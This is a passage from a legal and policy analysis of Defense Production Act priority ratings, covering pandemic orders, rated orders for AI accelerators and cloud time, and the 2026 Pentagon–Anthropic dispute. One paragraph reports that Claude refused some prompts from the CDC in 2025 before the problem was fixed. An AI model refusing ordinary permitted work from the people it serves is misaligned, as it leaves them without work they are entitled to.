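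Civilian use is small by comparison. Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Commerce together placed 1,631 ratings in seven years, less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Nearly half of Homeland Security's ratings were for supplies needed after hurricanes, wildfires and other natural disasters. A civilian office that rated an order for AI testing would be using an established procedure, but many of its officials might never have placed a rated order.

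It is hard to tell from the numbers how much time ratings save. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies can generally track the ratings they place but cannot see whether a company had to move other orders to meet them. Many ratings probably change nothing, because the supplier would have delivered on time anyway. But an industry association told GAO that ratings help companies get materials sooner when waiting times are long.

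Ratings also fail to reach some companies that need to know about them. Defense and health officials said that their own offices and contractors did not always understand how a rating applies through the supply chain, and the industry association had seen cases where ratings were not passed down to smaller suppliers. A factory can receive a valid rated order and still deliver late because a supplier treated the order for parts as an ordinary one. Both departments have responded with more training.

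### What happened in the pandemic

Civilian agencies' most prominent recent use of priority ratings was during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services rated orders under its own rules for health resources, which resemble the Commerce Department's. In one case, it added a rating to an existing order for respirator masks, and the manufacturer had to fill that order before unrated ones.

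The 2020 ventilator orders show how much a rating depends on money and spare capacity. On March 27, President Trump told the Department of Health and Human Services to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritize orders for ventilators. GM was already working with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator company, to produce them. In April the department signed a rated contract worth $489 million for 30,000 ventilators, and the two companies delivered them by the end of August.

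The rating helped the companies buy parts ahead of other customers, but they also had a large government payment, Ventec's design and part of an electronics plant in Indiana. Since GM had closed its car factories because of the pandemic, the work displaced little of its usual production. It is unclear whether the government could have forced GM to accept the contract. GM had never sold ventilators and could have tried to refuse on that ground, but it agreed to the work, so no court had to decide.

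Vaccine manufacturing displaced more of the other work because the factories were already busy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both gave priority to vaccine-related contracts. In February 2021 the Biden administration expanded Pfizer's priority to cover pumps for filling vials and specialized filtration equipment. Later that month Pfizer told Congress that it expected to raise its American shipments from about 5 million doses a week to more than 13 million by mid-March. New production lines and other improvements also contributed, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the ratings.

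The vaccine orders caused a more visible problem for patients who needed Tepezza, Horizon Therapeutics' medicine for thyroid eye disease, which can threaten sight. In December 2020 Horizon announced a shortage because the contract manufacturer Catalent had canceled its reserved production slots to make room for COVID-19 vaccines under government orders. Supplies did not resume until the following spring, so patients had to wait for treatment, though the government may well have been right to put the vaccine first.

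Vaccine makers abroad also complained. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked President Biden to let American companies export more raw materials for its vaccines. American officials replied that they had not banned exports, but a supplier with large rated orders at home had less to send overseas. In June the administration removed the ratings from supplies for three vaccines that Americans were not yet using, so that manufacturers could decide which of those orders to fill first.

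A rating is also less useful when too many buyers have one. Health officials told GAO that more than ten companies with ratings were trying at the same time to buy meltblown fabric, a filter material for masks and ventilators. In the spring of 2020, several agencies began meeting to discuss how new ratings would affect suppliers. The agencies could decide which project should get the fabric first, but another rating would not have increased the supply.

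### What a rating cannot do

An agency must pay for a rated order from its own budget, and a supplier may refuse the order if the agency cannot meet the supplier's normal payment terms. If a testing office can afford 200 servers, a rating may help it receive them sooner, but it does not provide money to buy more.

The government cannot use a rating to set the price. The rules stop a supplier from charging more for a rated order than for the same order unrated, but if the ordinary price doubles during a shortage, the government generally pays the doubled price.

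A priority rating does not create capacity. A supplier may respond by adding a night shift, but it does not have to build another factory. A rating also cannot shorten the time engineers need to install and test a new production line.

A rating governs the supplier's deliveries, but not how other buyers use what they purchase. The chemical plant that lost its place to the Navy can buy pumps from a competitor or wait a week for its order, and either way it can use them however it likes. To stop a customer from using a product for a particular purpose, officials would need to use the Act's separate allocation power.

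## Priority ratings for AI chips and cloud computing

A government office that needs AI computing power can buy AI chips, rent time on a cloud company's machines, or ask an AI developer for time on the developer's machines. A priority rating has the most force over an American company that already sells what the office needs, and much less over foreign factories and companies that don't sell access to their computers.

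### How a rating moves through the supply chain

Agencies usually buy complete servers, so a rated order for AI hardware would often begin with a server builder such as Dell. Dell would pass the rating on to Nvidia for the accelerators, and Nvidia would pass it on to its memory suppliers and chip manufacturers. The rating would only be a request to a factory in Taiwan or South Korea, but it would still affect which of Nvidia's customers got the finished accelerators.

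Accelerators in a large cluster constantly exchange data, so they also need fast switches and cables. If a laboratory placed a rated order for 625 servers with eight accelerators each but left out the switches, the server builder could not use the rating to get them, because the Code of Federal Regulations limits the builder's use of the rating to what it needs to fill the order. The laboratory would do better to order a complete working cluster.

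Contractors generally cannot use ratings to buy construction materials unless the materials go into a project that has its own rated order, or an agency gives specific permission. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that studies AI infrastructure, one Nvidia B200 accelerator uses 1,000 watts at peak power, so a cluster of 5,000 would need 5 megawatts for the accelerators alone. A laboratory without a suitable data center might need a rated construction contract as well, or its accelerators could arrive on time but go unused.

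### Foreign factories and security-of-supply arrangements

The Defense Department's agreements with friendly governments on priority delivery, known as security-of-supply arrangements, work in both directions, so partners can also ask American companies for priority. Commerce's rules name 16 partners. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, also includes Germany and India on its own list, which brings the total to 18:

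- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- **Europe:** Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden
- **Middle East:** Israel

Canada has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department. Taiwan has neither.

Security of supply arrangements are not legally binding and could fail in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021). A foreign company might receive priority from American suppliers for years and then refuse to prioritize American orders when its own customers faced shortages.

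South Korea's arrangement is especially relevant to AI because of the country's memory-chip factories. The trade magazine Defense and Munitions reported that South Korea committed to setting up a code of conduct under which its companies would "voluntarily agree to make every reasonable effort" to support American priorities. In March 2026, the Department of War listed codes of conduct for seven countries, but none for South Korea or Japan. If a company has not joined a code, the department asks its country's defense ministry to persuade the company to join or to help in some other way.

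These arrangements cover Defense Department contracts and their subcontracts. A civilian office that tests AI models would have no clear right to use the arrangements. It could ask the Defense Department to place the order on its behalf, or ask American diplomats to approach the foreign government informally.

Allied governments can also seek priority ratings for their orders from American companies. If Britain's defense ministry were buying accelerators from an American company, it could ask the Defense Department to endorse a rating and Commerce to authorize it. Allied governments can make similar requests for critical infrastructure through FEMA. An American laboratory with a DO order might then have to compete with an equally rated British order.

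American companies with factories abroad are a harder case. Micron is based in Idaho but makes some of its memory in Japan. The government could send a rated order to Micron in Idaho, where managers can influence which customers get the memory. It is less clear that it could enforce the order if a Japanese subsidiary owned the factory and had its own contracts to fill.

### A hypothetical order for 5,000 accelerators

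Suppose an American supplier expects to deliver 60,000 accelerators from January through March, 20,000 each month. It has promised 40,000 to a cloud company, 15,000 to a frontier developer, and 5,000 to universities and small businesses. The Pentagon then places a DX order for 2,000, due on March 31, and the supplier accepts it. Soon afterward, a federal office that tests AI models places a DO order for 5,000, due the same day.

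The supplier must generally accept the testing office's order too. The two government orders total only 7,000 accelerators, so the Pentagon's higher rating does not disadvantage the testing office. The supplier can still serve its private customers first, making their deliveries as planned in January and February and taking the 7,000 from March's production.

The private buyers then receive 53,000 accelerators by the end of March instead of 60,000. Commerce's priority rules have no formula for sharing the delay among unrated customers, so the supplier has to choose. It might cut every private delivery by about 12 percent, or protect its largest customer and make the smaller ones wait.

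| Buyer | Promised or ordered | Delivered by March 31, equal cuts | Delivered by March 31, largest customer protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pentagon (DX) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Testing office (DO) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cloud company | 40,000 | 35,333 | 40,000 |
| Frontier developer | 15,000 | 13,250 | 13,000 |
| Universities and small businesses | 5,000 | 4,417 | 0 |

The supplier could make the missing 7,000 in about eleven days of April. But if it has already promised April's production to other customers, they will have to wait too. The delay continues down the queue until the supplier expands production or a customer cancels an order.

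Now suppose an accident stops a South Korean memory factory in early January. The supplier has enough memory in stock for only 6,000 accelerators and cannot buy more before April. It must use that stock for the rated orders, so the private buyers receive nothing. The Pentagon gets its 2,000 accelerators, and the testing office gets 4,000 of its 5,000, with the rest arriving late.

The supplier could put the testing office's DO rating on its next memory order, but the South Korean company would be free to ignore it. If the memory came from an American factory, the rating would require that factory to serve the testing office ahead of, say, a phone manufacturer. The Pentagon has the best claim to help under the security-of-supply arrangement, but it has already received all its accelerators. The testing office still needs memory, but its civilian order falls outside the arrangement.

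### Renting cloud time instead

The testing office could avoid the memory shortage and much of the initial cost by renting accelerators that a cloud company has already installed. The Institute for Progress estimates that each H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, costs $45,000 installed in a data center, so 5,000 of them would cost $225 million.

The case for treating cloud time as a service under the Act is strong. Services include work needed to make or use industrial resources, according to the legal website PolicyRisk's summary of the definition. A cloud company does such work when it runs accelerators for customers. The U.S. Code also defines facilities to include buildings and services relating to their use, which fits a data center well. The Bureau of Industry and Security added definitions of both terms to Commerce's rules in 2024. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, suggested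 that the government might give itself priority access to cloud computing, either generally or in a crisis.

Commerce's rules do not apply to certain national security and emergency communications services, which come under a separate executive order. A cloud company might claim this exclusion by arguing that it provides communications. The exclusion might cover a data line between the laboratory and the data center, but it does not easily fit the computing done in the data center.

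Suppose the cloud company has 60,000 accelerators in the United States, all in use or reserved. The testing office places a DO order for 5,000 of them for 13 weeks, and the Pentagon has a DX order for 2,000 over the same period. That leaves 53,000 for other customers. If a power failure later left only 6,000 accelerators working, the Pentagon would keep its 2,000 and the testing office would get the remaining 4,000.

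Displaced customers, however, cannot recover the 13 weeks in which the government uses an accelerator, whereas a server delivered late can still do all the work its owner bought it for. The two orders would take about 15 million accelerator-hours from other customers, and any replacement time the company offered later would come out of its future capacity.

Some customers would also lose more than computing hours. If the cloud company took 7,000 of the 20,000 linked accelerators a developer was using to train a model, the developer might have to stop training, change its software and restart from the last saved copy. A sensible provider would first take machines from customers running many small, separate jobs, or from those who had bought cheap time that the company could interrupt.

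The government would probably be entitled to priority even over jobs that had already started. Commerce's scheduling rule, written mainly with goods in mind, requires suppliers to divert "items being processed or ready for delivery". But Congress gave rated contracts priority in "performance", a word that naturally covers a service already under way.

If the cloud company did not have enough machines, it could use the rating to rent time from a competitor. The company would probably need special permission from Commerce to use the rating to buy more accelerators from Nvidia, because it would keep them as its own equipment.

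### Computing power that a company uses itself

Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It uses many of them for its own models, but it has also rented TPU time to cloud customers since 2018. How far Google can rely on the own-use ground to reject a rated order depends on whether the government wants the chips or time on them.

If Google had sold no TPUs to outsiders in the past two years, it could probably reject a rated order for the chips themselves. If it had sold some, those sales would determine how many it had to supply. Google would find it much harder to refuse a rated order for TPU time because it already sells that service.

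The own-use ground may not protect the TPU time Google keeps for itself. It covers an "item", while the ground just before it mentions both "an item not supplied" and "a service not performed", which suggests that "item" does not include a service. Commerce removed its definition of "item" in 2024, so Google could still argue that the government can claim only the share of TPU time it normally rents out. If Google rented out 40 percent and used 60 percent for its own research, the government would then have to find its time within the 40 percent.

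The Agriculture Department's equivalent rule in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations avoids this ambiguity. It covers "an item or service" that a company provides only for its own use, and it limits the company's duty to the share of "similar services" it has sold. Google would have a much better argument if Commerce's rule had the same wording.

Google could also argue that a rating puts the government's order ahead only of other contracts, and that its own research is not a contract. This is a fair reading of section 101, but it would let any supplier defeat a rating by using all of its output itself. Commerce's rules require a company to schedule its operations to meet a rated order's delivery date, and they do not list the company's wish to use the product itself as a reason to miss that date. For a company that regularly sells computing time, the government probably has the better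 argument.

A developer that owns a data center and has never rented it out is in a stronger position to refuse an order. Commerce's rules let it reject an order for "a service not performed", and running computers for its own researchers is not a service to anyone else. Under the Agriculture Department's wording, it could refuse only a service "not capable of being performed", and a company with 100,000 accelerators would struggle to claim that it could not rent out 5,000. Commerce could try to get the same result by directing the developer to accept the order. A court would then have to decide whether "capable" in section 101 means that a company has the machines or that it is in the business of renting them.

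Developers that rent their computing power have less protection, because the government can send a rated order to the cloud company. The developer, like the company's other customers, may then have to wait.

### Transformers, turbines and the March 2026 order

Orders for electricity projects can be eligible for priority ratings even when the government is not the customer. Under the eCFR's *Industrial Priorities for Energy Programs*, a person can request authority to rate orders for scarce, critical and essential equipment if the project would maximize domestic energy supplies. A company building a gas plant beside its data center could apply for a priority rating on its turbine order.

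The Energy Department has had procedures since 1978 for deciding whether equipment is critical and essential to such projects, according to the eCFR. The White House order of March 13 let the Energy Secretary use the section 101(c) power independently of Commerce. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington, suggests that this change could gradually move industrial policy for energy from Commerce to the Energy Department. That would have important consequences for the power supply of AI data centers.

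Commerce still has a role after the change. In August, the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order, still described the power as split between the two departments and told officials to work with Commerce on the necessary findings. The March order also changed nothing for AI chips. The Energy Department can rate chips for its own approved programs, but only under authority delegated by Commerce.

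Grid equipment is scarce. In April 2026, President Trump called the supply of transformers and related equipment "dangerously limited" and cited long waits and dependence on imports, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. GE Vernova, the largest gas turbine manufacturer, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030 when the Institute for Progress wrote about the industry in 2025. The institute recommended using the Act to relieve these shortages.

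A rating can get equipment to one project sooner, but usually by making another wait. If the government moved a turbine from a power plant in Ohio to one in Texas, the country would have the same number of turbines. It is hard to see how that would maximize domestic energy supplies unless the Ohio plant was not ready to install it. The argument for a rating is stronger when the customer who has to wait is overseas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* says the government could use Title I to make manufacturers fill American orders before exports. But an American rating does not bind the foreign factories that make imported transformers.

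### Are there already rated orders for AI hardware?

Some orders for AI hardware probably carry priority ratings, since the Defense Department routinely rates its contracts and buys AI servers. But a rating is written into a contract between a buyer and a supplier, and officials do not need to announce it.

Published totals are unlikely to show whether priority ratings have been used to buy computers. The Energy Department's August order requires the department's nuclear weapons agency to report the number and value of its DO and DX orders each year, with figures for each site, but does not require a breakdown by product. If one of the agency's laboratories rated an order for a supercomputer, the purchase could be included in a total with pumps and steel and not be listed separately.

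Under the same order, when several programs pay for one component or service that can't usefully be divided, officials must give it the highest rating that any of the programs qualifies for. A safety team that tests models and would normally get a DO rating could therefore benefit from a DX rating if it shared a single machine with an urgent nuclear weapons program. However, the weapons program might use most of the machine's time.

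Commerce has used Title I more publicly for raw materials. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) describes an allocation order that took effect on August 27 and requires American sellers of shredded battery scrap and tungsten waste to reserve their monthly sales for American buyers. The order lasts a year unless Commerce changes it. It shows that the department is willing to intervene in a technology supply chain in peacetime, though it concerns neither chips nor a particular government purchase.

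### When a rating is worth the disruption

The best reason to use a rating is speed. Congress would not have to pass a new law while the Act remained in force, and an office with an approved program could place its order as soon as it had the money. If a developer planned to release a model in eight weeks and accelerators normally took six months to arrive, an office that ordered them the ordinary way would get them too late to test the model before release. A rating would also spare taxpayers from paying extra for earlier delivery.

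Priority ratings would also hurt other buyers. In the hypothetical example, the government takes 7,000 of the 60,000 accelerators that buyers were expecting. Some of the displaced customers would look elsewhere and might bid up prices. If agencies did this often, buyers could start ordering more than they needed as insurance, which would make the shortage worse. Foreign customers might also decide that American suppliers were unreliable.

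Ordinary purchasing will often be enough. A cloud company may have cancellations or unsold time, or may find room to maintain a good relationship with the government. An office that needs a few hundred accelerators for a month should not have to displace other customers. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Baker praises the Biden administration's "friendly" use of the Act during the pandemic, when officials worked out with companies what they needed. A testing office could likewise ask several cloud companies what they could provide before sending one of them a rated order.

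When the office does need a priority rating, it should usually use it to rent cloud computing rather than buy chips. The rented machines already work, and other customers can use them again when the tests end. A laboratory planning three years of research has less reason to use a rating to move ahead of other customers, because it can reserve capacity in advance.

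## Can a developer be made to supply its model on the government's terms?

The government can probably use the Act to make an AI developer serve it ahead of other customers. Whether the government could also remove the developer's limits on how customers use the model is less clear, and it would struggle to make the developer train a different model. These questions became practical in February 2026, when the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

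### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

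In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

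The Pentagon had a serious argument. Congress, the courts and the chain of command hold the military to account, and private companies do not normally decide what it may lawfully do. Lee, Loring and Ryan acknowledged both points in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (2026), a law firm's commentary.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Officials threatened to use the software "even if the company didn't agree", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

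Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, because a supply chain risk is by law a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, whereas an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defense. Judge Lin counted the threat to use the Act as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Anthropic won that case in August but lost a related one 2–1 in the federal appeals court in Washington in September. Its request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.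 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Neither court reviewed an order under the Defense Production Act, because the government never issued one.

### Three possible demands

An order under the Act could have asked Anthropic for several different things. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguished ordinary priority access from an order to supply Claude without its contractual limits and an order to retrain it. The government would need to establish more for each:

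| Demand | What the government would have to establish |
|---|---|
| More of the existing product, on existing terms | A model is a material or service, and Title I can make the developer accept the order |
| The same model without usage limits | Both of those points, and a power to impose terms the developer does not offer |
| A retrained model | All of the above, and that the new model is still the same product or that Title I also covers new ones |

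### More of the product on existing terms

A developer that runs its model for customers over the internet is providing a service, but one that delivers a copy for a customer's own servers is arguably supplying a product, which the Act counts as a material. The developer might object that Congress meant physical goods in short supply, while copying a model costs almost nothing. But section 101(a) does not require scarcity for an ordinary rated order, and the computing time needed to run the model is often scarce anyway. Rozenshtein notes that agencies already use the priority power for software and IT services. President Biden's use of the Act to require reports from AI developers also makes it harder to argue that the law does not cover AI, although he relied on Title VII.

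Section 101(a) also lets the President require "acceptance and performance" of defense contracts, so a developer could not escape a rated order by declining to sign it. A developer might point out that the same sentence gives this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On that reading, officials may stop a company from putting other customers first but may not make it take business it has chosen to avoid. The government could answer that priority would mean little if a supplier could defeat it by refusing every government contract. This answer is convincing when the company already sells the product to others.

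If a military command needed ten times its usual amount of Claude during a crisis and Anthropic's servers were full, a rated order could make Anthropic run the command's requests before those of its commercial customers. The command would still have to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

A rated order could also keep a supplier working while the government moves to a competitor. Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to serve his department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. Neither man needed the Act, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The move took longer than planned. In September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had been moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court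 to rehear its Pentagon case*).

Some of the Pentagon's defenders would leave companies more freedom than the Act does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticized Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. But he accepted that a company may decline the government's business, whereas the Act generally requires a company to accept valid rated orders for products it sells.

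### The same model without usage limits

The Pentagon most likely wanted the existing model without the two prohibitions. Its lawyers could have argued that deleting a clause from a contract leaves the product unchanged, and evidence from the later lawsuit supports that argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model the military was already running. These facts helped Anthropic in court by undercutting the claim that it might sabotage an operation, but they would have hurt it in a dispute under the Act because they suggest that Claude works the same way with or without the policy.

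Anthropic's best reply is that software customers mainly buy permission to use the software. A television station that buys the right to show a film once has not bought the right to show it for ten years, even though the file is the same. Anthropic could therefore argue that Claude without usage limits is a product it does not sell to anyone. This argument is reasonable, but it would let any seller treat a condition of sale it cared about as a feature of the product.

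The government would also need the power to set the terms. Anthropic could refuse a rated order by arguing that the Pentagon would not meet its regular terms of sale. Officials might respond that those terms cover price, delivery and warranties, not how customers use what they buy. The rule against giving the government worse terms than other buyers would help officials little, because the Pentagon's usage policy was already looser than the one for commercial customers. Commerce could try to override the refusal, but a court might then ask whether section 101 gives it that much power.

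The allocation power is worded more broadly. The President may use it "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this language favors the government, though he quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's case is "a slam dunk".

Those words can also be read more narrowly. An official who allocates steel to tank factories may attach conditions to its use, such as a ban on reselling it, but that power does not necessarily let the official strike out conditions in the steelmaker's own contracts. Few precedents help settle the question, because the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, describes the wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

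Hegseth would probably have needed the Commerce Secretary's help to use the allocation power, since Commerce holds it for most industrial goods and services.

Hegseth's three-day deadline for Anthropic also departed from the normal procedure for rated orders. Commerce's rules normally give a supplier 10 or 15 working days to answer. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest, since refusing could bring criminal penalties, and to ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days.

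Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat of an order was enough to change Anthropic's behavior. By then, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

Even a lawful order would not have resolved one of Amodei's objections, that Claude was not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons. The government could remove the ban on that use, but it could not make Claude reliable enough for it.

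### A retrained model

Changing the contract would not help if the model itself refused a request. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. But if a developer would not cooperate, the government might have to demand that it train the model differently.

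The government has two arguments that this would be an ordinary order. First, the Act's definition of services includes work needed for the development of a "critical technology item", and retraining a model could fit that description. Second, Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov, a version fine-tuned for national security customers, so officials could say they wanted more of a service the company already performed.

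But Anthropic adapted Claude for purposes it had agreed to. Lee and colleagues argue that stripping out a model's safety training produces "a fundamentally different system", whose behavior may be unpredictable. Evidence in the California case supports this. To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic must train a new one to replace it, rather than update it like ordinary software. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test each new model before approving it. A model that needs new testing is hard to call the same product.

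Much would depend on the size of the change. Some additional training to make Claude answer a health agency's questions about pathogens looks like customization. Training it to help choose human targets, after the developer deliberately trained it not to, looks much more like ordering a new product. The Act gives judges no obvious way to distinguish the two.

If a retrained model is a new product, the government must rely on a broad reading of Title I. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that officials can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily produce. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress should have clearly stated any intent to grant such a power. Commerce's default rule on items a company does not supply partly supports him. The General Motors ventilator order did not resolve the disagreement,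 because the company agreed to the work.

The nearest precedent for forced retraining comes from the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI relied on it to try to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing special software. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it wanted. The FBI would have had a better case under a law like the Defense Production Act, which expressly lets the President compel companies to perform contracts. But judges might still hesitate to make a company build something it considers harmful.

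Forced retraining would also be hard to carry out. The order would bind Anthropic but not its engineers, who could resign. Those who stayed might do the work badly without willfully breaking the law, and officials would struggle to tell a poor effort from an honest failure.

### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for measures of great importance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency rely on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. Days before Hegseth's ultimatum, the court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, a decision Rozenshtein counts as another use of the doctrine.

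The doctrine would not help a developer resist an ordinary rated order, because Congress authorized those in plain words.

An order to remove usage limits is a closer case. The government could argue that changing one clause in one contract is not a major question. Congress also wrote the Act to let Presidents direct industry, so some compulsion is to be expected. But judges would consider the full power the government claimed. If "upon such conditions" lets officials delete any term a supplier sets, it would affect every company that sells software, chemicals or aircraft parts. A developer would have a respectable argument that the order raises a major question, but it could not count on winning.

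The doctrine is a serious obstacle to forced retraining because the government would be claiming that a 1950 law that doesn't mention software design lets the President decide how the most capable AI models behave. Lee and colleagues see a related problem under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 decision in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman needed legal authority to take over steel mills, even in wartime.

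Courts might still be more cautious than usual when national security is involved. In April 2026, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A judge who weighed the harms the same way might leave a compelled contract in force for months before deciding whether the Act authorized it.

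### The First Amendment

The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), a free-speech group, applied this principle to AI in a brief supporting Anthropic. It argued that the choices people at Anthropic made about what Claude says and refuses to say are a form of expression, and that the Pentagon was demanding the company change its point of view.

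The argument depends on whether training a model counts as expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that a social media company can be expressing itself when it uses algorithms to decide which posts to show. However, several justices questioned how far that principle extends. A developer also has less control over any particular sentence its model produces than an editor has over a newspaper.

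Older cases about computer code offer support to both sides. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. The government could likewise argue that it cares about what Claude does for the military, not the opinions Claude expresses.

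The free-speech argument is therefore very weak against an order for more of the existing product, which would not change Claude's output. It is only slightly stronger against an order to remove usage limits. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Congress could require universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funds, even though many law schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members. The court reasoned that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. Letting the Army use a model for another purpose seems similar, especially when the results stay on classified systems and nobody would mistake them for Anthropic's opinions.

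The free speech argument is a serious objection to forced retraining, because Anthropic would have to teach its model to give answers that the company had deliberately trained it to refuse. But a developer would have a stronger case arguing that the Act does not authorize the order, since a judge could accept that without deciding whether training is speech.

In August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The ruling protects a developer that complains about the government's terms, but it did not decide whether the government may impose them.

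### A power that any administration could use

Free-market critics saw Hegseth's threat as part of a larger problem. Grabow calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", and the Cato Institute, which published his essay, joined FIRE's brief. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI policy, accepted that the government could stop buying from Anthropic but attacked the supply chain designation as an attempt to destroy a company for its political and philosophical views.

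Republicans had earlier called Biden's reporting rules for AI developers overreach. Hegseth was threatening something much more coercive. Lee and colleagues argue that an administration that tells a company how to design its model is regulating AI, whatever it says about deregulation.

The critics are right that another administration could use the same power for different ends. Section 101 allows conditions that "promote the national defense", whether loose or strict. If that wording lets one defense secretary remove a ban on autonomous weapons, it would also let the next one require a person to approve every strike.

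Safeguards on the government's own copy of a model are the easy case, because a buyer can usually ask for them in the contract. On the day of Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement that it said prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI also built protections into its technical system and arranged for its staff to work alongside government personnel. The Act would matter only if a developer refused to include a safeguard the government wanted.

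The government can also use its position as a buyer to restrict changes to a model. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless they get approval. This protects a unit from losing its software during an operation, but it could also delay a developer that found a dangerous fault and wanted to replace the model quickly.

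Access for safety testing resembles the demand for more of an existing product. If a developer already sells access to a model, a federal testing office with an approved program could place a rated order and move ahead of other customers. The office might still need different terms, because testers try to make a model do harmful things. If the developer's usage policy prohibited such attempts, the office would have to rely on the same disputed power that the Pentagon wanted to use against Anthropic.

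It is harder for the government to compel a developer to supply a model that nobody outside the company has used, because the developer could say that it does not supply that model to anyone. That argument would be harder to make if the developer shared the model with chosen companies but refused the government. No order was necessary for Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company announced in April 2026 that it would deploy for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access.

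The government might also order the developer to run the tests. A company that evaluates models for paying customers would generally have to accept such an order. One that tests only its own models could object that it does not provide this service to others. The Biden administration avoided this problem by requiring reports on tests, as Boak described in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024).

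Safeguards are hardest to require in the version of a model that the public uses. Hegseth wanted to change the terms on which his own department used Claude, and a rated order is at least designed for government purchases. A safety official would often want to change the model that millions of other people use, and buying a safer copy for the government would not protect them. Control of the civilian market requires a finding of scarcity, which makes little sense for a model that anyone can copy. Even if the government got around that requirement, a developer ordered to retrain its public model could raise the same objections as Anthropic, including FIRE's argument that a developer's choices about its model's behavior are protected speech.

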